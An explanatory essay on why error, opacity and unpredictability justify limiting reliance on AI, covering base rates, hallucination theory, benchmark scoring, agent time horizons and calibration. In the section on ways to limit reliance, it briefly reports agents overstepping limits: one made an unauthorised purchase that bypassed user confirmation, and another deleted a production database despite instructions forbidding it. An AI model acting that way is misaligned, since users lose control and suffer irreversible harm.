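# Error, opacity and unpredictability as reasons to limit reliance on AI systems

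## What does it mean to limit reliance on an AI system, and on what grounds?

To limit reliance on an AI system is to restrict what people may do based on its output, or what the system may do by itself, before anyone has established that the output is right. Hospitals, banks, welfare offices and software firms all have to decide how strict these limits should be. Three facts usually come up in these decisions: AI systems make mistakes, their inner workings are hard to understand, and they sometimes behave in ways that nobody foresaw. Each fact can hold without the others, and a measure that deals with one may do nothing about the rest, but people often mention them together. The University of Cambridge's *Limitations of AI*, a guidance page for researchers, includes imperfect accuracy, unsuitable tasks and the "black-box nature" of many models in a single short list.

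### Systems that learn from examples

In an ordinary computer program, a programmer writes the rules, and anyone can in principle read them to work out what the program will do in a given case. In machine learning, developers instead start with an adjustable mathematical function and feed it example data, and a training procedure changes the numbers inside the function (its weights) to reduce its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how this works in deep learning, the method behind the leading systems, where data passes through many layers of simple connected units. The developers choose the data, the layout of the network and the training objective, but they do not write down what the finished system should do in each case. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*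 (2020), a collection of technical notes on self-driving vehicles, states that the design of such systems "determines how they learn, but not what they will learn".

The missing specification makes it hard to check whether a component is safe. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, examined ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics and software. The standard assumes that engineers can write a complete statement of what each component must do to be safe, then check the component against it. Nobody can write such a statement for a component that recognises pedestrians, because rules capture the category "pedestrian" only in part and examples have to supply the rest. A training set is a poor substitute for a specification that can cover infinitely many cases, because it contains only the cases someone collected, and the dangerous ones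 are often rare.

Learned systems come in several kinds. A prediction system takes data about a case and returns a score or a category, such as the risk that a borrower will default or the presence of a tumour on a scan. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, generates text from patterns in a large body of writing. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. It is now usually a language model with access to software tools such as a web browser or a database.

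Suppose a benefits office uses a prediction system to screen 10,000 claims for fraud. One claim in a hundred is fraudulent (the base rate), so there are 100 fraudulent claims and 9,900 honest ones. The system correctly classifies 95% of the claims in each group. The office has to decide what happens when the system flags a claim. It might stop the payment at once, send the file to a caseworker, or do something in between. The Dutch welfare scandal involved similar stakes. *The limits of AI* (Bhardwaj, 2025) recalls that AI flagged thousands of innocent families in that case as potential fraudsters.

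### Reliance and trust

Reliance means acting on a system's output, or letting the system act, without independently establishing that the output is right. If an office stops a payment because the system flagged the claim, it relies on the flag. If a caseworker first checks the documents and reaches her own finding, the office relies on the flag much less. But it still relies heavily on the system for unflagged claims if it pays them all without checking them.

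Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust from reliance: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". Their review, *Trust in automation*, which later work still draws on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People may also have to rely on a system that they do not trust very much, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty affect how far people rely on an AI system, but not how far they trust it.

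Some philosophers doubt that "trust" is the right word for machines. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) takes up Annette Baier's 1986 view that to trust someone is to rely on their good will, not merely on their dependable habits. An AI system has no good will towards a patient, so on this view a patient can rely on it but cannot trust it as she trusts a doctor. Others hold that trust is simply reliance, and *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) treats the question as open. The benefits office can leave the question open too, because it can decide what a flag may trigger regardless of how its caseworkers feel about the system.

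Too much reliance and too little both do damage. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted their autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. They also describe a cruise ship, the Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned, so that it drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See call excessive reliance misuse and insufficient reliance disuse, terms they take from earlier work. A restriction on an AI system therefore needs a reason, since it may prevent people from benefiting from the system.

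### Ways to limit reliance

Lee and See note that reliance is often a matter of degree, and the ways of limiting it range from banning the system to monitoring it lightly.

- Barring a use. The office may forbid the system for fraud screening altogether, or forbid any stop of payment that rests on a flag alone.
- Narrowing the scope. The system screens only the types of claim on which the office has tested it, and people handle the others.
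- Requiring approval of each output. Nothing follows from a flag until a caseworker has confirmed it. The approval step has to bind the system. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator made an unauthorised purchase that bypassed the user's confirmation.
- Referring doubtful cases. The system deals with the claims on which its confidence is high and passes the remainder to a person. This helps only if high confidence really does go with being right.
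- Making actions reversible. The office suspends a payment for a week instead of cancelling the entitlement. With an agent, the equivalent is to work on a copy of the data or to keep a backup. Rabanser and colleagues also cite the coding assistant of the software company Replit, which deleted a production database (the live one) despite instructions that forbade it.
- Monitoring with the power to stop. Somebody watches complaints and error rates across the whole deployment and can switch the system off.

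An office can combine these measures, which place very different demands on its staff. A ban applies before the system produces anything and needs no case-by-case attention. Approving each output takes a great deal of attention, possibly thousands of times a month, from people who may come to expect the system to be right. Some laws now require human supervision, but that requirement does not by itself make supervisors good at catching errors. Keeping actions reversible still lets some errors through, but it limits the harm they do.

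Reversibility and the power to stop a system matter more when the system is an agent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, agents pose heightened risks because they act autonomously, making it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. An agent can delete a database before anyone notices, whereas a system that only flags cases for review gives a caseworker time to catch a mistake.

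### Three grounds that come apart

Error is the most familiar reason to restrict reliance on an AI system. It is measured by the error rate, the share of cases in which the output is wrong, which means little unless the task and population it applies to are also stated.

A system is opaque when the people who need to know the reasons for its output cannot know them. Even the builders of large learned systems are in this position. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that developers had only a minimal ability to explain why a model made one decision rather than another. Opacity also depends on who is asking. A short formula that the benefits office understands is opaque to the claimant if the office keeps it secret.

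Predictability is how well someone can foresee, before a run, what a system will do or whether it will succeed. It too depends on who is making the prediction and what they want to predict.

Many medical treatments are opaque without having a bad record. Doctors have used paracetamol since 1887, yet its package insert, quoted in *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy*, describes the precise mechanism behind its effect on pain and fever as "not established". According to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require knowledge of a drug's mechanism for approval if the drug shows safety and some efficacy. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* counts 49 drugs with unclear mechanisms among the 583 that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, or about 8%. In *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar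 Disorder?*, Belmaker (2025) disputes that lithium is the best treatment for bipolar disorder but counts it among the useful ones. He writes that decades of biochemical research have produced no clear, proven mechanism for it, and that the theory that led John Cade to try it was completely false. These examples show that opacity and a high error rate are separate objections, though they don't show that any particular AI system has a record as good as a tested drug's.

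Salay and Czarnecki's study of car software is further evidence that opacity hinders inspection far more than testing. They asked how much of the checking recommended by ISO 26262 engineers could still do if they had a specification for a component but could not interpret its inner workings. Weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it, they found that about a quarter of the verification methods, such as design inspection, remained usable, compared with 97% of the testing methods.

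Unpredictability is different from error, as chess shows. An amateur playing a strong chess engine cannot predict its moves, because if she could, she would play as well as it does. But she can be very confident that she will lose. The mathematician Norbert Wiener noted in a 1959 lecture, which became *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), that a checkers program that learned from its games could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, using tactics that might be quite unforeseen. Unforeseen moves do no harm in a board game, because every legal move is harmless in itself and only the result counts. But if an agent has access to a company's database, one surprising step may do damage even when the final result is correct.

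A system can also make errors when it is transparent and predictable. Suppose the benefits office replaces its learned system with a rule that flags every claimant who has moved house in the past year. A clerk could apply this rule by hand, explain each flag in a sentence and predict every output, but most of the people it flags could still be honest. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability because a failure may be predictable.

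Two systems can share an error rate while one is much easier to predict. Suppose two agents each complete 50 tasks out of 100, but one succeeds at the same 50 every time while the other's successes are random. A manager can give the first agent the tasks it is good at and do the others herself, but she can't do this with the second. Rabanser and colleagues criticize tests that report only an average success rate, because an agent that fails predictably can have the same average as one that fails randomly. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares several systems that all perform at 62.5% on average and finds some of them easier to predict than others. It adds that full predictability is not always necessary, or practical.

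In real systems, the grounds affect one another, but their remedies differ. Opacity can hide an error from the people who would have corrected it, and unpredictable behaviour makes last year's error rate a weaker guide to next year's. If the benefits office attached a truthful explanation to every flag, claimants could contest the flags more easily, but the share of wrong flags would stay the same until somebody acted on the explanations. Restricting the system to simpler claims might reduce errors but leave the system just as opaque.

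### From Wiener to the black-box debate

Wiener's article was an early warning that machines can act faster than their supervisors can understand them. It argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. Wiener allowed that people may, in principle, come to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they may do so long after it has finished its task, when their criticism is useless.

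A switch does not solve this, in Wiener's view, because the person at the switch needs to know when to use it. He compared the supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. He also gave the example of a bottle factory run for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory makes no mistake by its own standard, because it does what its owner set it to do. Wiener concluded that people who start a process that is too fast and irrevocable to interrupt had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

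In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a paper on the work that automation leaves to human operators. Opacity became a public issue in the 2010s, when courts, lenders and hospitals were using or trying out algorithmic scores, and deep learning was producing accurate systems that no one could interpret. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and lawyers argued over whether it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In medicine, some commentators wanted doctors to prefer simpler models they could understand, even if that meant losing some accuracy. Their opponents replied that doctors had long prescribed drugs whose workings nobody could explain, and that patients needed evidence that a treatment or diagnosis was right.

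## Why do machine-learning systems keep making errors?

Machine-learning systems make errors for several reasons. More training data or a larger model removes some errors, but others would remain even with unlimited data and the best possible method. An organisation that plans to wait for a better version of a system therefore needs to know which kind it is dealing with.

### Sources of error

Sometimes the inputs do not determine the outcome. Suppose that 100 claims at the benefits office have identical records, and 30 of them are fraudulent. No system that uses only those records can separate the 30 from the 70. Its best option is to classify all 100 as honest and be wrong about 30. Statisticians call the error rate of the best possible rule the Bayes error. If η(x) is the probability that a claim with record x is fraudulent, the best rule errs on such claims with probability min(η(x),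 1 − η(x)), the smaller of the two. The Bayes error is the average of this quantity over all claims. Training on a million more claims with the same fields would not lower it. The office would have to record new information about each claim, such as bank transactions, which it may have good reasons not to collect.

A system may also have too little data to learn from. More examples help, but with diminishing returns. To halve the typical error in an estimated fraud rate, the office needs about four times as many claims. The problem is worst for rare cases. If only three claims in the training set come from self-employed fishermen, anything those three happen to share will look like a pattern.

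A model can also make errors because it fits the problem poorly, however much data it has. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from the two before it. The sentences "She lost it and was completely out of..." and "He lost it and was completely out of..." need different endings ("her mind" and "his mind"), but a trigram model uses only the words "out of" and cannot tell them apart. If the two sentences are equally common, it gets at least half of the endings wrong. Newer models can have milder forms of this problem. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues point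 out that language models process text in chunks (here D, EEP, SEE and K) instead of single letters, and that reasoning can overcome this.

The labels in the training data may be wrong. If clerks at a benefits office mistype a few findings at random, the mistakes will mostly average out in a large dataset. But if investigators have looked for fraud mainly in certain neighbourhoods, the records will miss fraud elsewhere, and adding more records of the same kind will reinforce the false pattern. Language models may similarly repeat factual errors in the text they were trained on.

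Finally, a system can make errors when conditions change and the cases it receives in use differ from those developers used to train or test it. This difference is called distribution shift. A recession may bring in claimants unlike any in the training data, or fraudsters may learn what triggers a flag and avoid it. An unusual question can have a similar effect on a language model. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may lead some models to answer wrongly because it is rare in their training text.

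| Source of error | Does more data of the same kind help? | Does a larger or better model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs do not determine the outcome (Bayes error) | No | No |
| Too little data | Yes, with diminishing returns | Not by itself |
| Poorly fitting model | Only a little | Yes |
| Wrong labels | Yes if the mistakes are random, no if they are systematic | Rarely |
| Distribution shift | No, the new conditions need new data | Sometimes, if the model has learned more general patterns |

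Researchers cannot tell from an error rate which of these sources produced it. If a fraud system stops improving at 95% accuracy, the remaining 5% may be Bayes error, or there may be a better method that nobody has tried. One way to investigate is to give the same data to many teams and see whether any does much better than the others.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a large-scale test in which teams of researchers predicted outcomes for families in the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study. The study had followed children born in large US cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages one, three, five and nine, and had just collected the data for age 15. The organisers gave the teams nearly 13,000 variables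 about 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. They also supplied six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and the teams had to predict the same outcomes for families whose results they had not seen.

Two of the outcomes concerned the child: school grades and "grit", a measure of perseverance. The others were whether the household had been evicted, how much material hardship it had suffered, whether the main caregiver had been laid off and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. 160 teams submitted valid predictions, using everything from simple regressions to complex machine-learning methods.

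The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every family the average from the training data. The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple benchmark regression did almost as well with four variables: three facts about the mother and an earlier measure related to the outcome. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so most of the methods made similar errors.

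This is good evidence that a better algorithm would not have helped much with this dataset. It is weaker evidence about the Bayes error, since about 2,000 training families is few for thousands of variables, and the surveys may have left out facts that matter. Lundberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 of the families in depth. Their paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, concludes that unpredictability should be expected in many tasks of this kind, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. The result does not apply to every prediction task, because a scan may show a tumour that is already there, whereas a survey of a nine-year-old's family cannot record a layoff that happens five years later.

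### What a flag means when fraud is rare

A system can classify most cases correctly and still be wrong about most of the cases it flags. The benefits office's system correctly classifies 95% of fraudulent claims and 95% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 claims, 100 of them fraudulent, it flags 95 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones, so only about 16% of its flags are correct. If the office stopped payments because of a flag alone, about five in six of the people it cut off would be honest.

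The share is low because the base rate is low. If 10% of the claims had been fraudulent, the same system would have caught 950 frauds and flagged 450 honest claimants, and about 68% of its flags would have been right. At a base rate of 1%, most flags would be right only if the system wrongly flagged fewer than one honest claim in a hundred.

This arithmetic also shows how an accuracy figure can mislead a buyer. A vendor might test the system on a sample in which half of the claims are fraudulent, since it is easier to test on many frauds than on a few. In that sample 95% of the flags would be right, but only 16% would be right when the office used the same system on its own claims. A system that never flagged anybody would catch no fraud, yet it would be right about 99% of the office's claims, a higher accuracy than the vendor's 95%.

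Only five of the 9,410 unflagged claims are fraudulent, so the office has much better grounds for paying an unflagged claim without a further check than for stopping a flagged one.

### Why language models generate falsehoods

Language models can generate falsehoods that sound true, which researchers call hallucinations. Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong. They argue that hallucinations have the same statistical causes as ordinary classification errors.

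The argument starts from how developers build a language model. In pretraining, they fit a base model to a huge body of text, so that the probability it gives each piece of text roughly matches how often that text occurs there. In post-training, they adjust the base model to make it more useful and truthful. The mathematical result concerns the base model and assumes that the training text contains no errors. This assumption makes the result stronger, because real training text does contain errors.

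Now take all the plausible statements the model could generate and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Kalai and colleagues define a classification task called Is-It-Valid, in which someone must say which set a statement belongs to. Half of the test statements come from the true training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. Any base model can serve as a classifier for this task: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. The result links how badly this classifier performs to how often the model generates errors:

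err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have the following meanings.

- err is the probability that the base model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the classifier puts in the wrong set.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives them and the total probability they have in the training text.

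The inequality follows from the two ways the classifier can fail. It may accept an error as valid, but only if the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so if the classifier accepts many errors, the model also generates many. The classifier may also reject valid statements that are common in the training text, because the model gives each of them a low probability, at most 1/|E|. If δ is small, the model must then give low-probability statements about as much total probability as the rejected statements have in the training text. The |V| valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, which is very little, so the rest must lie on errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake concerns only half of the test statements.

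For a question about someone's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio term is about 0.5%. If the classifier misjudges 20% of statements about birthdays and δ is close to zero, the model must generate a false answer at least 39% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why δ should be small in a base model. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how poorly a model fits its data. If the model gave its high-probability statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce the loss, so training tends to remove the discrepancy. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (a form of post-training) and less so afterwards, which fits this account.

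The inequality implies that the familiar causes of classification error also cause errors in generated text. When the classifier must do badly, because the facts follow no pattern or the model fits poorly, a calibrated base model must generate falsehoods.

### Facts that appear once

Some facts, such as people's birthdays, cannot be worked out from other facts. For these arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, to derive a lower bound on a base model's hallucination rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

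The facts a model has seen can indicate how often it will err, through a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. In the same way, a large share of birthdays mentioned only once in the training text, for instance in an obituary, indicates that the text leaves out many others, which the model is likely to get wrong. A model seldom gets Einstein's birthday wrong, because many documents mention it.

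The full bound is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and N is the number of training examples. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. The third term is a correction for chance, and it is small only when there is a lot of data: with 100 million examples it comes to about 1.5 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated method exists whose error rate is hardly above the singleton rate, so the bound cannot be raised by much. More data helps here only if it fills in the missing facts. Text that repeats Einstein's birthday does nothing for anyone else's.

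The result does not prove that every AI system must hallucinate, although some writers have claimed that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that never hallucinates because it answers only from a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The bound allows this because the program is not designed to match the distribution of the training text, so its δ is large. The same can be true of a language model if post-training teaches it to abstain, or if it looks facts up instead of recalling them. The theorem gives no minimum error rate for such systems. It explains where hallucinations come from, but not why developers have not since eliminated them.

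### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. If a model has a 10% chance of being right about a date, stating the date earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none. The paper compares two imaginary models with the same knowledge. One answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain and never hallucinates, while the other always guesses. The second scores higher, so developers who select models by score will choose it.

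Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but it could still score "I don't know" below an answer containing hallucinations. They think another specialised hallucination test would achieve little while the tests developers care about most still reward guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that the main benchmarks deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, a test meant to draw answers only from models that are more than t confident should deduct t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The deduction is one point at t = 0.5 and nine at t = 0.9. A model that is right with probability p then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) for answering, which is above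 zero only if p is greater than t. Some exams for people have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

This half of the paper is less well supported than the theorem. Guessing clearly maximises a score that has no penalty for mistakes. But the claim that such scores keep real models hallucinating is a claim about how developers behave, and Kalai and colleagues support it with a survey of benchmarks, not an experiment that trains otherwise identical models under different grading rules. Search tools do not remove the incentive, because a model that searches and finds nothing still scores better by guessing. They also do little to prevent mistakes such as miscounting letters, where the model already has the necessary information.

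### How often current models answer wrongly

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs a test that does penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. The main score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and scales the result to run from −100 to 100. Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. This matches the rule Kalai and colleagues propose, with t set at 0.5.

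The newest version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, appeared in October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers, at 68%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

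The term "hallucination rate" is easy to misread here. It is not the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis takes only the questions that a model did not answer correctly and calculates on what share of them it gave a wrong answer, as opposed to a partial answer or none. The published scores are enough to work out roughly what two of the leading models did with each 100 questions:

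| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | about 59 |
| Wrong | about 22 | about 5 |
| Partly right or no answer | about 10 | about 36 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions on this test correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon. But when it fails to answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer about two times in three, despite instructions to abstain when unsure. About one in four of its definite replies is wrong, compared with about one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With no penalty for wrong answers, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Gemini 4 Carbon 59. If each wrong answer cancels out three right ones, Claude Fable 5.1 scores about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 44.

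A low hallucination rate is not enough either, because a model can achieve one by almost never committing itself to an answer. On the original question set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page lists MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, at 1%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the net score. A model that abstained from every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested.

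Models have improved greatly on the original questions. In November 2025 only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on the same version, and the highest share of correct answers rose from 39% to 67%. Guessing has changed much less in some of the most knowledgeable models. At launch, the hallucination rate was 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4, and Claude Fable 5.1's later scores on the same version imply a rate of about 73%. This pattern fits the distinction between the two halves of Kalai and colleagues' argument. Larger models and more data fill gaps in knowledge, but they don't by themselves teach a model to abstain when it lacks an answer.

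None of these percentages is an error rate for everyday use. Jackson and colleagues deliberately chose questions that are hard for current models, whereas most people ask easier questions and can let the model search the web.

### Errors over many steps

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and a single wrong step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 100-step task therefore succeeds about 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and about 90% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable. To finish 99 out of 100 such tasks, an agent could make only about one error in every 10,000 steps.

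The independence assumption often fails, and then the formula can be far too pessimistic. Suppose an agent never errs on easy tasks, which make up 90% of the total, but errs on 10% of the steps in hard ones. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes all of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, so it succeeds 90% of the time instead of the 37% given by the formula. In general, the more the errors cluster in particular tasks, the more tasks are completed without any.

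The formula also treats every error as final. An agent that finds and repairs half of its errors in time raises its chance of completing the 100-step task from 37% to about 61%, and one that repairs nine in ten raises it to about 90%. Self-correction works best when something outside the model exposes the mistake, such as a failed software test or a column of figures that doesn't match the recorded total. It is less dependable when the model can check its answer only against what it has learned. A model that has learned a false date may well miss the error when it rereads its answer. Checking also can't undo an irreversible step, such as deleting the only copy of a database. An uncorrected error can also spread, as when an agent misreads an income on a form and uses the wrong figure in every later calculation.

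Tests of agents on tasks of different lengths show these effects in practice. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, reports a "time horizon" for each model. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then have the model try the same tasks. They fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model itself runs.

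The horizon shrinks when the user needs more than an even chance of success. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) puts the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR's first estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. The 50% horizon grew almost fivefold between the two models, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. METR has since revised its tasks and reported longer 50% horizons for newer models, so these figures show how much the horizon depends on the required success rate, but not what the latest agents can do.

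In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord explained the original data simply by proposing that an agent has a constant chance of failing (a constant hazard rate) during each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Success then declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/T). A model with a one-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes, a 90% horizon of about 9 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than one minute. Ord found that this explanation fitted the data well. He took this as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them can mean failing the whole task, but he left open whether the pattern would hold for other sets of tasks.

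Ord's model works fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and METR measured 15. It does much worse for Claude Opus 4.5, where it predicts about 93 minutes and METR measured 27. Opus 4.5 failed more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant hazard would imply. This may be because of the clustering described above, in which an agent fails some tasks whatever their length and completes others almost without error. METR's estimates for long tasks are also very uncertain, because it had few tasks that were long enough. The choice of curve matters most to people who can tolerate very few failures. A constant hazard would give Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about four minutes, but its results on short tasks suggest that the true figure was lower.

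## Can a system signal when it is likely to be wrong?

The amount of work needed to supervise a system depends largely on how easy its errors are to spot. Suppose a system decides 10,000 claims for the benefits office and gets 1,000 wrong. If the wrong decisions look just like the right ones, caseworkers have to check nearly all 10,000 claims to find nearly all the errors. If most of the errors are among 2,000 claims on which the system reports low confidence, caseworkers can find most of them by checking only those claims.

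### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its observed accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A calibrated system may still be no help in finding errors. For example, an office might have 10,000 claims to decide and enough caseworkers to check 2,000 of them. Two calibrated systems each decide 90% of the claims correctly. System A reports 90% confidence on every claim, while System B reports 99% on 8,000 claims and 54% on the other 2,000.

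| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that caseworkers check | 2,000 at random | the 2,000 at 54% confidence |
| Errors among these claims | 200 | 920 |
| Errors among the other 8,000 | 800 | 80 |
| Error rate on the other 8,000 | 10% | 1% |

System B has better discrimination: its confidence scores better separate right outputs from wrong ones. Researchers often measure discrimination by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a ranking no better than chance scores 0.5. System A scores 0.5 and System B scores 0.9.

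Recalibration cannot turn System A into System B, because the usual methods rescale the scores without changing their order, so the same cases still rank lowest. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compared real systems with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If a system has accuracy *a* and answers a share *c* of the cases, the ideal ranking makes all its answers right when *c* is at most *a*, and a share *a/c* of them right otherwise. With 90% accuracy and 80% of cases answered, the ideal system would make no errors, compared with 1% for System B and 10% for System A. Rabanser and Papernot found that rescaling the scores did little to close such gaps. Methods that add new information, for instance by combining several models, did more because they can change the order.

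### When to answer and when to refer

In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow analysed when a system should answer and when it should abstain. Suppose a wrong decision costs €500 on average, counting the harm to the claimant, and a caseworker can decide the claim instead for €100. If the system is right with probability p, letting its decision stand has an expected cost of (1 − p) × €500, which is below €100 only if p is above 0.8. In general, if c is the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error, the system should answer only if

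p > 1 − c

With c = 0.2, the threshold of 1 − c is 0.8. All of System A's decisions clear it, so the office refers no claims and pays €500,000 for 1,000 errors. System B's decisions clear it on 8,000 claims, so the office pays €40,000 for 80 errors and €200,000 to refer the other 2,000 claims, a total of €240,000. The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks similarly rewards language models for answering only when their confidence exceeds a threshold, t, which corresponds to 1 − c.

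To apply the rule, the office only needs to know which side of the threshold a case falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at c = 0.2 it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Calibration still matters because a misleading confidence score can put a case on the wrong side. If a system reports 90% confidence when it is right only 70% of the time, the office lets decisions stand at an expected cost of €150 each when a referral would have cost €100. Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that his rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off.

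An office that can't quantify the harm of an error can instead compare how a system performs across the full range of confidence thresholds. In selective prediction, a system answers only the cases whose confidence score meets a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers the risk if the confidence scores are informative. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. System A's curve is flat at 10%, while System B's stays at 1% up to a coverage of 80% and then climbs to 10%. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) explains that performance in selective prediction depends on how well the confidence score ranks cases by their chance of being right.

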